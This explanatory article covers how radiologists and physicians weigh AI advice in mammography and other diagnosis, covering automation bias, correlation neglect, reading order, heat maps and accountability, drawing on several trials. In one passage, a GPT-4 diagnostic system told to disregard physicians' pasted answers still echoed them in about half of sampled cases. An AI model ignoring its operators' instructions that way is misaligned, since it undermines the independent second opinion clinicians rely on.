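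People may also check less without any social motive. *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a theoretical paper, models a worker who weighs the personal burden of checking against the standards by which an employer judges results. In this model, a tiny difference in the ability to verify an AI's work can lead to sharply different behaviour. Some workers do better with AI, while others hand over too much, even though all of them act rationally.

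A simpler calculation shows why a small difference can matter. Suppose a reader makes a full search of an unmarked image only if

p × g × L > c

Here p is the chance that the AI has missed a cancer, g is how much a full search raises the reader's chance of finding it, L is the reader's loss from a miss, and c is the effort of the extra search. The product on the left is the expected benefit of searching fully. If it is close to c, being slightly better at finding missed cancers is enough to move a reader from fully searching no images to fully searching all of them.

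If p is one in 1,000, g is one half and the full search takes ten extra seconds, the reader should search fully when avoiding a miss is worth more to them than 20,000 seconds of their time, or about five and a half hours. Almost any radiologist would value it more than that. Saving time therefore poorly explains carelessness in a conscientious reader, though fatigue or the extra false alarms that come with looking harder might help explain it. The calculation also leaves out habit, although few readers decide separately for each image how much effort it deserves.

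### Blame as a reason to defer

A reader may be blamed for a miss, and the AI's recorded opinion can change who receives that blame. Suppose a woman develops an interval cancer and her lawyers obtain the earlier mammogram. If the AI had flagged the right place, the record will show that the reader overruled a correct warning. If neither had flagged it, the reader can point out that the software did not flag the area either.

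False alarms carry less risk for the reader. A woman recalled because of a wrong prompt faces an anxious wait and perhaps a biopsy, but few people would call the recall negligent. A reader who wanted only to avoid blame would therefore recall everyone the AI flagged and worry less about finding cancers it had missed. That would reduce under-reliance on correct flags but increase over-reliance on wrong ones.

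No reader could follow this strategy fully. In the earlier example, the AI would mark about 418 of the 4,000 examinations that one person reads in a year, and only about 20 of those would show a cancer. Recalling every marked examination would overwhelm the clinics, so readers have to overrule the software hundreds of times a year. Each time, they leave a record that would look bad in the rare case that the software was right.

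The reader experiments described so far cannot test this argument about incentives, because nobody could sue a participant over a test image. Some of their results are even the opposite of what it predicts. The Strasbourg radiologists dismissed about half of the false alarms they reviewed, and the NHS readers recalled fewer healthy women with false prompts when they could see the AI's output. Both groups might have dismissed fewer false alarms under a real threat of litigation.

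Blame can also make people more careful. Wiles and colleagues cite research showing that people who expect others to evaluate their judgements scrutinise the evidence more closely. Whether accountability leads a radiologist to search the images or defer to the AI may depend on what the service examines afterwards. Checking only whether readers agreed with the AI rewards agreement, so the service can give them a reason to form their own judgement by also checking what they recorded before seeing the AI's opinion.

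Researchers disagree about whether people feel less responsible when they share work with an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) starts from the prediction that people will hold themselves more responsible for a bad outcome after working with an AI than after working with a colleague. This makes some sense, since software cannot be embarrassed or dismissed, so only the human can answer for the result. The paper's first study uses an imagined scenario about approving loans.

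The managers in the Wiles experiment moved in the opposite direction, but only where the company's organisation chart included AI. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one manager's organisation had named its AI agent Kevin and that, when something went wrong, people asked why Kevin had made a mistake. Wiles and colleagues call the result an accountability wedge, a gap between the party people hold responsible and the one that can face consequences. They recommend that a named person answer for each AI agent's work and that organisations set minimum standards for reviewing it.

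In a screening programme, the person held responsible for a miss could be the radiologist who read the image, the arbitrator, or whoever chose the software and its threshold. Who is held responsible affects who has a reason to be careful. If only the reader is responsible for a miss, the service has less reason to investigate whether the threshold was too high. If the service is responsible for everything the AI does, the reader may see unmarked images as somebody else's responsibility.

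Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes understanding a system's limits, staying aware of automation bias and being free to disregard or reverse its output. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before they go on sale, although the requirement does not yet apply to such devices. People who are free to overrule a machine may still not notice when they should. Cymek's students could add any mark they liked and were told to look for defects that the robot had missed, but they still found fewer of those defects than the students who worked alone.

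## How readers weigh the AI against their own reading and a colleague's

Being free to overrule the AI helps only readers who can judge when to do so. They need some idea of how much weight the AI's opinion deserves relative to their own, and how far both opinions rest on the same evidence. Probability theory shows how an ideal reader would weigh the two opinions, and researchers have compared real radiologists with that ideal.

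### What two opinions are worth together

The calculation is simplest in odds. If 6 women in every 1,000 screened have cancer, the odds that a screened woman has it are 6 to 994, or 0.0060. A new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that evidence appears in women with cancer than in women without it.

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

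The AI in the earlier example marks 85% of cancers and 10% of healthy women, so its mark has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.10 = 8.5. A mark raises the odds of cancer to 0.051, a probability of about 4.9%.

Suppose that a radiologist also finds the image suspicious, and that this radiologist's suspicions are eight times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. If the suspicion is independent of the AI's mark, it multiplies the odds of cancer by eight, to 0.41, and the probability rises to about 29%. But if the radiologist reacted to the same feature as the AI, and would have done so whether or not it was cancer, the suspicion adds no information and the probability stays at 4.9%.

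Most real cases fall somewhere in between. The AI and the radiologist examine the same image, but the radiologist may also know about a lump or have last year's mammogram for comparison. They also miss different cancers. In the Strasbourg experiment, human first readers missed four cancers that showed only as an asymmetry between the breasts or a denser patch, and the AI missed none of that kind. If the radiologist's suspicion has a likelihood ratio of 3 once the AI's mark is known, the probability in the example is about 13%.

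The absence of a mark is also evidence. This AI leaves 15% of cancers and 90% of healthy women unmarked, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.17. If the radiologist's suspicion alone puts the probability of cancer at 4.6%, an independent AI reading that marks nothing lowers it to 0.8%. So a radiologist who drops a suspicion because the AI marked nothing may be reasoning well.

### Counting the same evidence twice

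A reader who assumed independence when there was none would put the woman's chance of cancer at 29% instead of 4.9%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. More information never makes a perfectly rational person's decisions worse on average, but *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that it can do so for someone who neglects correlation.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out when this happens. In their model, a person and an AI each hold some equally strong clues to a yes-or-no question, and they have some of the clues in common. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Each side adds up its clues as a log-odds score, which is positive if they favour "yes". A person who neglects correlation then combines the scores like this:

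combined score = own score + β × AI's score

The weight β stands for trust. At 1 the person takes the AI's evidence at face value, and below 1 they discount it.

If a person has ten clues and the AI has only three of the same ten, adding the AI's score counts those three twice. If they are misleading, they now mislead twice as much, and the AI adds no new information to correct them. In the model, a weak enough AI makes the person less accurate whenever the overlap λ is greater than 1 − β/2, where β is the person's trust in the AI. That threshold is one-half at full trust and three-quarters at half trust.

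The model also implies that a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. Suppose a person is right 76% of the time alone, trusts the AI fully and already has 90% of the AI's clues. By Kong's formula, the team's accuracy falls as the AI improves from guessing to being right about 65% of the time, because a better AI gives the person more evidence to count twice. After that, the AI's new clues begin to outweigh the double-counting, and the team becomes more accurate than the person alone once the AI is right about 74% of the time.

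The loss in this example is small, however. At its lowest, the team's accuracy is 75.1%, less than one percentage point below that of the person alone. Only an AI much worse than its user causes a loss, so mammography software that performs about as well as a radiologist would not. When the person and the AI are equally capable, the ideal weights on their scores are equal. A fully trusting person who ignores the overlap also weights the scores equally, and so gives the same yes-or-no answers as an ideal person but is too sure of them.

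Overconfidence matters more in screening than in this version of the model, which starts from even odds. A screening reader starts from a 6 in 1,000 chance of cancer and recalls a woman when that chance rises to a level that is still fairly small. Two opinions based on the same harmless shadow could therefore lead to a recall if the reader counts them as separate evidence.

Undertrust can limit the harm from double-counting, because a redundant opinion does less damage when readers discount it, but it also wastes good advice from an accurate AI. Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from online workers who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, although the workers gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight they should have. With the stronger of the two language models, they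 would have done even better by copying its answers. The data ruled out complete correlation neglect, and the estimated overlap was only 7% for one language model and 13% for the other, too low for double-counting to do much harm. The test supports the part of the model about undertrust but did not confirm its more surprising prediction about double-counting.

### Radiologists given probabilities

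Radiologists probably share more evidence with an AI than quiz-takers do, because the radiologist and the AI look at the same image. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied this outside screening, with 227 radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's estimated probability for each abnormality and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged every answer against the average opinion of five experienced specialists.

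The AI, an academic system from 2019, matched the specialists better than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its estimates did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, although their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

The AI helped radiologists in some cases and hindered them in others, and these effects cancelled out on average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when it gave a middling probability. Those who had been unsure when reading alone also did better with it, while those who had been confident that nothing was wrong did worse.

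To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in which the radiologist's two sources of evidence have separate weights.

log-odds with AI = b × AI's evidence + d × radiologist's own log-odds

An ideal reader, who counts only what the AI adds to their own reading, would give both a weight of 1. In the best-fitting version, the weight on the AI (b) was 0.26 and the weight on the reader's own reading (d) was 0.88. At a weight of 0.26, an AI mark with a likelihood ratio of 8.5 would count as if its ratio were 1.7. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. Some discount is right when evidence overlaps, but in Kong's model, an ideal person working with an equally capable AI discounts both opinions equally. These radiologists gave their own reading most of its full weight, although the AI was better than most of them.

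A radiologist who adjusts too little in the right direction still ends up nearer the truth, so underweighting alone cannot explain why the AI did harm. In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists also treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, which can move their judgement away from the truth.

Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, and a radiologist sees a shadow that makes it 70% likely in one patient. The AI analyses the same shadow and estimates 40%. This should make the radiologist less certain, because the AI would normally give a much higher figure for a shadow this plain. Instead, the radiologist compares the 40% with the usual 10%, takes it as support and becomes more certain.

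According to the model, neglecting the overlap pointed the radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of their assessments. In those cases, seeing the AI's estimate increased their average error by 0.042 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, they had reason to move in the right direction with no risk of overshooting, and their average error fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, the direction was right but they could overshoot, and their average error rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these changes nearly cancel out, which is consistent with the flat average.

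The explanation is less certain than the finding that the AI did not help on average. The researchers had not registered the comparison between models in advance, and the comparison assumes that the probabilities a radiologist reported without AI capture everything in the image that the radiologist and the AI both used. But a low opinion of the software is an unlikely alternative explanation. The radiologists had read about its performance and seen 50 examples of its output, and only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it inaccurate. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same underweighting in an experiment where the AI gave plain recommendations instead of probabilities.

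Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each X-ray, given how the radiologists in their study behaved. The best arrangement sent nearly every case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who could not see the AI's estimate. Even when the calculation gave missed diagnoses a very heavy weight, radiologists read only about half of the cases, mostly without AI. A screening programme that hides the AI's opinion until the human has finished reading avoids some of the same problems, but someone must still combine the two opinions later if either reader flags the woman.

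### What consensus panels do with an AI's flag

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and Lunit's software each read the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged an examination, it went to a consensus discussion. The trial found that software could replace one of the radiologists without reducing cancer detection. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, later examined how the consensus panels handled flags from different sources.

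The positive predictive value (PPV) in the table is the share of recalled women who turned out to have cancer. Multiplying it by the share recalled gives the last column. For example, for flags by the AI alone, 4.6% × 22% is about 1%.

| Flagged by | Examinations | Recalled | PPV | Cancers found per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
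| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 25.0% | 9.7 |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.3 |

When only one of the three readers had flagged an examination, the panels were three times as likely to recall the woman if that reader was a radiologist as if it was the AI. When two had flagged it, the panels were also more likely to recall her if both were radiologists than if one was the AI. Yet they found about seven times as many cancers per flagged examination when the two were the AI and a radiologist.

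The last column is a fairer comparison than the PPV, because a panel that recalls only the most convincing 4.6% of a group will find cancer in a high share of those it recalls, even if the group as a whole contains few cancers. The AI's advantage when it flagged alone is more than sixfold by PPV but about twofold in the last column. The twofold difference is based on 19 cancers against nine, so it could be due to chance.

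The difference is smaller still for invasive cancer, which has spread into the surrounding tissue. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* gives PPVs for invasive cancers alone of 13% when only the AI had flagged the woman and 3.07% when only one radiologist had. That implies 10 or 11 invasive cancers from the AI's flags and eight from the radiologists', out of nearly equal numbers of examinations. The AI's advantage remained large when two readers had flagged the woman, with a PPV of 17.9% if one of them was the AI and 2.26% if neither was.

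The table also gives a rough idea of how much each reader's agreement was worth. Compared with examinations that only one radiologist had flagged, the odds of finding a cancer were about 22 times as high when the AI had flagged them too, and only about three times as high when the second radiologist had instead. Two people with the same training may be suspicious of the same harmless features, in which case their agreement is weak evidence. The panels recalled 57% of the women whom both radiologists had flagged, as though that agreement were strong evidence. This is consistent with correlation neglect, but the panel members also examined the images themselves, and two radiologists may agree most often on signs that other radiologists would also find suspicious.

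Dembrower and colleagues think that the panels relied less on the AI than on fellow radiologists. This would require the panels to know whether the AI or a radiologist had raised a flag. In AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they offer another explanation, that the AI flagged signs that were less obvious to the human eye. The recall rates cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the flags were not randomly assigned to the AI or radiologists.

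They also do not show how many cancers the panels wrongly dismissed. The panels chose not to recall 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged. Nearly all of these decisions may have been right, since two radiologists had already cleared the images. If the panels had recalled women flagged only by the AI at the same rate as women flagged by a single radiologist, about 181 more women would have come back for tests. The researchers planned to look for interval cancers among the dismissed women once enough time had passed. Those cancers would be the actual cases of under-reliance, and every figure in the last column is a minimum until they are counted.

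AuntMinnie shows images of two of the 19 cancers that only the AI had flagged and the panels then accepted. One was a 9 mm invasive tumour that had spread to a lymph node in a 55-year-old woman. Both radiologists had passed her mammogram, but the AI scored it 73 out of 100. A panel can evidently recognise a cancer that two readers have missed if the AI prompts it to look again.

### Hiding who read first

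To find out whether the source itself matters, researchers need to vary it at random and sometimes conceal it. Sossavi and colleagues did both in Strasbourg. For each of the four second readers, they randomly chose whether the first reading of a case came from the AI or from one of five radiologists. They separately randomised whether the second reader was told the source. All marks appeared as the same kind of box, so they did not reveal the source.

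The researchers had set the software to match the sensitivity of the human first readers, and at that setting it raised more false alarms. Its specificity appears to have been 71.5%, compared with an average of 84.5% for the human first readers. Sossavi and colleagues report 79.5% in their abstract, but their full results give 71.5% for the software alone and 79.5% for the final decisions after a radiologist had reviewed its marks.

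The second readers removed many of the AI's false alarms, but not enough to make up for its worse first readings. Their final decisions were right for 80.8% of breasts when the AI had read first and 85.0% when a radiologist had. At a realistic cancer rate, the researchers estimate 208 recalls per 1,000 women with the AI first and 168 with a radiologist first, both far above what a screening programme would accept.

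Sossavi and colleagues compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, to separate the second readers' behaviour from the software's accuracy. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the AI (odds ratio 2.14). Most of the difference came from false alarms, which the second readers dismissed more readily if the AI had raised them.

This behaviour could mean that readers trusted a colleague more than a machine, or only that they found the AI's errors easier to spot. Some of those errors were easy to spot, such as the marks on coarse specks, and for 23 of the 304 false marks, two experts who looked afterwards found only normal tissue. When a radiologist raises a false alarm, it is usually over something that would make a colleague hesitate too. The odds ratio also pools cases in which the second reader knew the source with cases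 in which it was hidden.

Comparing readings with the source hidden and disclosed is a better test of whether knowing the source matters. Second readers corrected the first reader in 13.6% of readings when the source was hidden and 19.1% when they knew it. These are shares of all readings, not just the erroneous ones, and the reported p-value of 0.029 fits 60 corrections out of 440 and 84 out of 440. According to the abstract, the rise came from learning that the first reader was an AI. According to the results section, it came from learning the first reader's identity, which would include human first readers.

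If the AI does account for the rise, mistrust is only one possible reason. Before the experiment, the second readers had studied a one-page summary of the software's performance and common failures. A reader who knows that the software tends to mark harmless specks has good reason to dismiss a box it drew around a speck. That knowledge is of little use when the source of the box is hidden.

The second readers also dismissed 13 correct flags, all of them the AI's. Chance is a poor explanation, because humans had made about half of the first readers' 316 correct flags. But the second readers knew that the flag came from an AI in only seven of the 13 cases. In the other six they saw no label, although they may sometimes have guessed the source. One would expect this nearly even split if the label made no difference and something about the flags themselves was unconvincing. The cancers were mostly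 small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm, and Sossavi and colleagues suggest that some of the AI's boxes were too large or too small to draw attention to them.

The study had only four readers and 13 dismissed cancers, too few to be conclusive. More than a third of the women had cancer, which may have made the readers unusually vigilant, and the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. One of the researchers, Mickaël Tardy, works for Hera-MI, which makes the software. Still, the random assignment protects the comparison between disclosed and hidden sources from bias better than anything in ScreenTrustCAD does.

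### Radiologists who would not change their minds

Under-reliance is easiest to see when readers give their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiologists to look for clinically significant prostate cancer on the MRI scans of 75 men, 23 of whom had it. The task was diagnosis, not screening. For each case, the radiologists recorded their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer.

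Radiologists working alone were right in 63.2% of cases on average. With the AI's advice they were right in 66.2%, and the AI by itself was right in 69.3%. On average, a radiologist disagreed with the AI in 22.6 cases and changed the diagnosis in 4.6 of them, or 20.4%. When radiologists overruled the AI, they were right 44.4% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question.

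If the radiologists hardly ever changed a diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, these averages give a rough estimate of the two reliance ratios. On average, they wrongly kept about ten diagnoses each and correctly switched about 3.4 times, which gives an RAIR of 0.25. They correctly kept about eight and wrongly switched about 1.2 times, which gives an RSR of 0.87. The RSR is high mainly because they resisted most of the AI's advice, good or bad.

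Some of that resistance was reasonable. The AI's area under the curve on these scans was only 0.73, well below that of good mammography software, and its lead over the assisted radiologists in this session could have been due to chance. But the radiologists' accuracy was also low, and the AI scored higher, so its low accuracy was not a reason for them to keep their own answers.

At least 30 days later, Chen and colleagues showed each radiologist a page of statistics with their own accuracy, the AI's, and their accuracy with its help. The radiologists had to answer a question about the figures before continuing. They then read 100 cases, this time with the AI's output visible from the start, and followed it slightly more often than before. However, on the 50 cases that appeared in both sessions, their accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 65.7% the first time and 70.0% for the AI. When they overruled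 the AI in the second session, the AI was right nearly twice as often as they were.

The radiologists knew things that the AI did not. In the first session, a majority vote among the eight assisted radiologists was right in 73.3% of cases, better than the AI alone. Individual readers kept their own mistakes as well as their insights, and voting removed some of the mistakes. In the second session, the vote was right in 75% of cases, no better than the AI's 76%.

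A reader who gives the AI too little weight can still follow its false suggestions or miss cancers it has not marked, so these results need not contradict the experiments in which radiologists made those errors on mammograms. Suppose a radiologist recalls any woman whose chance of cancer seems to be above 3%, and gives full weight to their own evidence but a weight of only 0.26 to the AI's, as Agarwal and colleagues found.

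A radiologist sees a faint distortion and estimates a 4.6% chance of cancer, but the AI doesn't mark it. Even at a weight of only 0.26, the missing mark lowers the estimate to 2.9%, and the radiologist decides not to flag it. This is over-reliance if the distortion is cancer. On the next image, the radiologist estimates a 1% chance of cancer for a spot that the AI marks. At full weight, the mark would raise the estimate to about 8% if the evidence were independent. At a weight of 0.26, it raises the estimate to only 1.7%, so the radiologist sends the woman home, which is under-reliance if the spot is cancer.

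Over-reliance appears when a reader's own view is so close to the decision threshold that even weak evidence can change it. Experiments with many borderline images and wrong advice will find this error. Under-reliance appears when a reader would need strong evidence to change their view and discounts the AI's advice, which experiments will find if readers have already committed to an answer.

### Whether a colleague gets the same treatment

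In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists appear to have given the AI's opinion less weight than that of a radiologist of similar accuracy, and in Strasbourg the second readers were quicker to overturn it. Neither result fits the idea that radiologists treat the AI as a trusted equal whose opinion they hesitate to question.

However, the AI's status may have had little to do with it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues used advice written by people and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate under either label. The Strasbourg readers also dismissed six correct flags without knowing their source. Together, these results suggest that what the AI marks and what readers know about its record matter more than how it is labelled. A radiologist may similarly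 discount a junior colleague with a reputation for false alarms.

The weight readers give an opinion also differs from the effort they put into their own, and the teammate hypothesis is mainly about effort and responsibility. A panel decides to dismiss an AI's flag after the reading is over, so its decision is not evidence of how carefully the radiologists searched when they knew that software would check the same image. They could distrust the AI's judgement of doubtful spots and still count on it to catch an obvious cancer they had overlooked. The results in this section therefore weaken the claim that readers defer to the AI as they would to a colleague, but do not show whether they leave part of the search to it.

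Radiologists also differ so much that an average may describe few of them. In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% did better with the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines five years of ordinary hospital use of an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the AI found no clot, radiologists diagnosed one in only 2 to 3% of cases, and that rate hardly changed. But some radiologists disagreed with the AI much more often than others, and the differences were still large after five years. The researchers add that hospitals may encourage agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and legal claims, so radiologists who come to agree with the AI more often may not trust it more.

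## When readers who can check the AI still defer: order, explanations and confidence

Readers who could have checked the AI may follow it instead because of when its opinion appears, what explanation comes with it, or whether the software gives an opinion on every image. A screening programme can change these more easily than it can change how readily each radiologist disagrees with AI. Such changes may reduce deference, but they can take time or cause readers to reject more good advice.

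### Reading before or after the AI

People who see someone else's answer first tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Readers may anchor on the AI's opinion if they see it first, or on their own if they have already recorded one. Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's should therefore reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared two ways of showing AI output to 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the output together with each image. The other recorded provisional diagnoses before seeing the output, and could then revise them. The second group agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnoses.

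The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but the group that saw its output from the start gained only slightly because they also followed its errors. Recording a diagnosis first took no extra time overall, but radiologists who did so found the AI's advice less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Anchoring on the AI was minimal for findings that could threaten the animal's life, so radiologists may check more carefully when a mistake would be serious.

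Reading first gave much less protection in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026), a Milan experiment with six radiologists and 200 mammograms. The radiologists saw half of the false AI suggestions before deciding and half after a first reading. According to AuntMinnieEurope, they followed 36.1% of the suggestions they saw before deciding and 33.9% of those they saw after a first reading. With 180 cases in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about ten percentage points, so reading first may have helped moderately or not at all.

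In those later cases, readers gave up a correct first impression for a wrong suggestion, so forming an opinion first does not guarantee that readers will keep it. The false suggestions in Milan differed from the AI's real output by only one BI-RADS category, and a radiologist can move by one category without feeling that they have missed anything. The veterinary radiologists had to decide whether a finding was present, which may have made them more reluctant to change their answers.

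Outside medicine, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found, as expected, that delaying the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance, but people then reject more correct advice or never see it. Overall performance did not change.

The two effects can cancel out. In the earlier example of 200 test images, the AI is wrong on 20 that the reader would judge correctly alone, and right on 30 that the reader would get wrong. If reading first prevents three cases of over-reliance and adds three of under-reliance, accuracy stays the same. A more accurate AI would be wrong on fewer of the images the reader judges correctly and right on more of those the reader gets wrong, so the same reluctance to change a first judgement would cause more errors than it prevented.

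Kunar's participants missed fewer targets when they searched before the cues appeared. Kunar also let people choose whether to see the cues, but few chose to see them. A button that reveals the AI's marks could therefore prevent over-reliance mainly because readers would rarely use it.

The extra time needed to read a scan before seeing the AI's output varies. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of research on lung nodules in CT scans, found two studies that compared the orders. Sensitivity was about two percentage points higher when radiologists read the scan first. However, adding AI in that order lengthened reading, whereas showing its output from the start saved time. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from a European radiology society, also describes showing the output from the start as faster,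 with minimally poorer performance. If reading first added ten seconds to each mammogram, a reader with 4,000 cases a year would spend another 11 hours on them.

At least one large screening trial, MASAI, has used this order. Its readers viewed each examination first without the AI's marks and then with them (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*). Hiding the marks did not remove all of the AI's influence, because the software had already scored each examination from 1 to 10 and assigned a second reader only to those that scored 10. Readers could therefore get a hint of what the AI had found from the number of readers assigned.

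### A randomised trial of first and second opinions

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) also compared the two orders, but in diagnosis from written cases rather than screening. Seventy American physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, worked through up to six cases in an hour with a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Twenty-seven could use the AI from the start. The other 43 first answered using ordinary reference sources, then showed the AI their answers and could revise them.

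In a trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion, and the AI alone scored 87%. The true difference could be anywhere from about two percentage points in favour of the AI going second to eight in favour of it going first. The researchers designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference, so it cannot rule out a smaller one.

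On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. This would make sense if people discount advice once they have committed to an answer, because this AI was usually better than the physicians. The researchers planted no errors in its output, so the trial cannot show which order better protects physicians from bad advice. The second opinion lowered scores for diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases and raised them in 52.

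Order also affected the AI's output. In the second-opinion group, physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to disregard those answers in its own analysis, but its output still contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. Everett and colleagues conclude that the AI had sometimes anchored on the physician's answers. Mammography software that analyses only the image cannot copy a radiologist in this way, but a system that also reads the radiologist's notes could.

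The physicians who had answered first wrote to the AI more as they might to a colleague, thanking it and praising its ideas. This suggests the order of work can affect whether people treat an AI as a teammate. The researchers did not test whether the friendlier physicians also deferred more.

### What a heat map can explain

Another possible remedy is to show readers why the AI reached its opinion. In Milan, the explanations were heat maps made with a method called Grad-CAM. A neural network turns a mammogram into coarse grids, each recording how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much slightly strengthening its pattern would raise the score for the AI's answer, then adds the weighted grids together and ignores negative totals.

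heat at a place = max(0, w₁ × pattern 1 + w₂ × pattern 2 + …)

The bright areas of a heat map are the parts of the image that raised the AI's score the most. The calculation does not use the biopsy result, so the heat map can be as clear for a wrong answer as for a right one.

If the software mistakes a harmless overlap of tissue for a tumour, the heat map colours the overlap. The reader looks there and sees something dense, which makes the AI's answer seem justified. But the map adds only the location of what the software reacted to, so treating the dense spot as confirmation counts the same evidence twice. If the software misses a cancer, the map may be blank there or draw attention somewhere else.

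Pesapane, who led the Milan experiment, similarly warns in AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heat map can make an incorrect assessment more convincing. He writes that readers should treat it as a reason to look again and never as reassurance.

In his own experiment, however, readers followed about half as many false suggestions with heat maps as without. The rate fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when the suggestion came first and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. The least experienced pair improved the most. When they saw the suggestion first, their rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. On the mammograms where the researchers had left the AI's suggestion unaltered, readers were 90.1% accurate with heat maps and 86.2% accurate when they read alone.

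The heat maps may explain only part of the fall. The phase with heat maps always came last, when the radiologists had already seen every image twice and met many false suggestions, so practice or growing suspicion could also have contributed. The size of the effect is also unclear. The statistical model gives an odds ratio of 0.56 for suggestions that came first, but the raw counts (65 of 180 and 32 of 180) give 0.38, a larger reduction.

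The way the researchers created the errors could also have helped readers spot them. They changed the AI's category, but if the heat maps still came from its original analysis, some would have fitted the false category badly. For instance, a reader might have seen a strong suspicion paired with a faint map. When software makes a real error, the same faulty analysis produces both the category and the map, so there may be no such clue.

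An earlier randomised study by Jabbour and others, published in *JAMA* in 2023, had less encouraging results. It tested AI advice on the diagnosis of hospitalised patients. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

In another mammography experiment, four radiologists judged whether lesions in 200 cropped images were benign or malignant. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports that heat maps alone did not make them more accurate, but heat maps combined with the AI's stated certainty did. The certainty, rather than the heat maps, seems to have changed their minds. Because the images were cropped to the lesions, the radiologists did not have to search for them.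 The result therefore does not apply to cancers that software leaves unmarked.

The effort of checking an explanation may account for some of these differences. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes an experiment by Vasconcelos and others in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them was simpler than doing the task. A heat map that marks a coarse, harmless speck meets that condition, but a blank map does not, because checking it means searching the whole image.

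Explanations can also make people more willing to accept AI without helping them judge it. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which written explanations from a language model made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten British specialists were more willing to adopt an AI for assessing lung cancer when it came with any of three kinds of explanation. They also said the explanations helped them confirm or challenge its output, but their ratings do not show whether they caught more of its errors.

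### Scores and silence

If a stated certainty can change a radiologist's mind, the meaning of the number matters. A calibrated score of 87 would mean that 87% of the women who received it had cancer. Many software scores only rank images by suspicion, so the share of women with cancer at a score of 87 could be far lower. In RSNA's report of the Cologne experiment, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output to reduce automation bias. This could help if the probabilities were calibrated, but a reader who mistook a ranking for a probability might defer more.

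Software can also withhold its output where it is unreliable. Developers usually estimate the benefit by assuming that people who receive no output behave as though they had no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients for acute respiratory failure.

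Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it, deciding whether to treat the patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers the conditions for which the researchers judged the AI's prediction potentially harmful.

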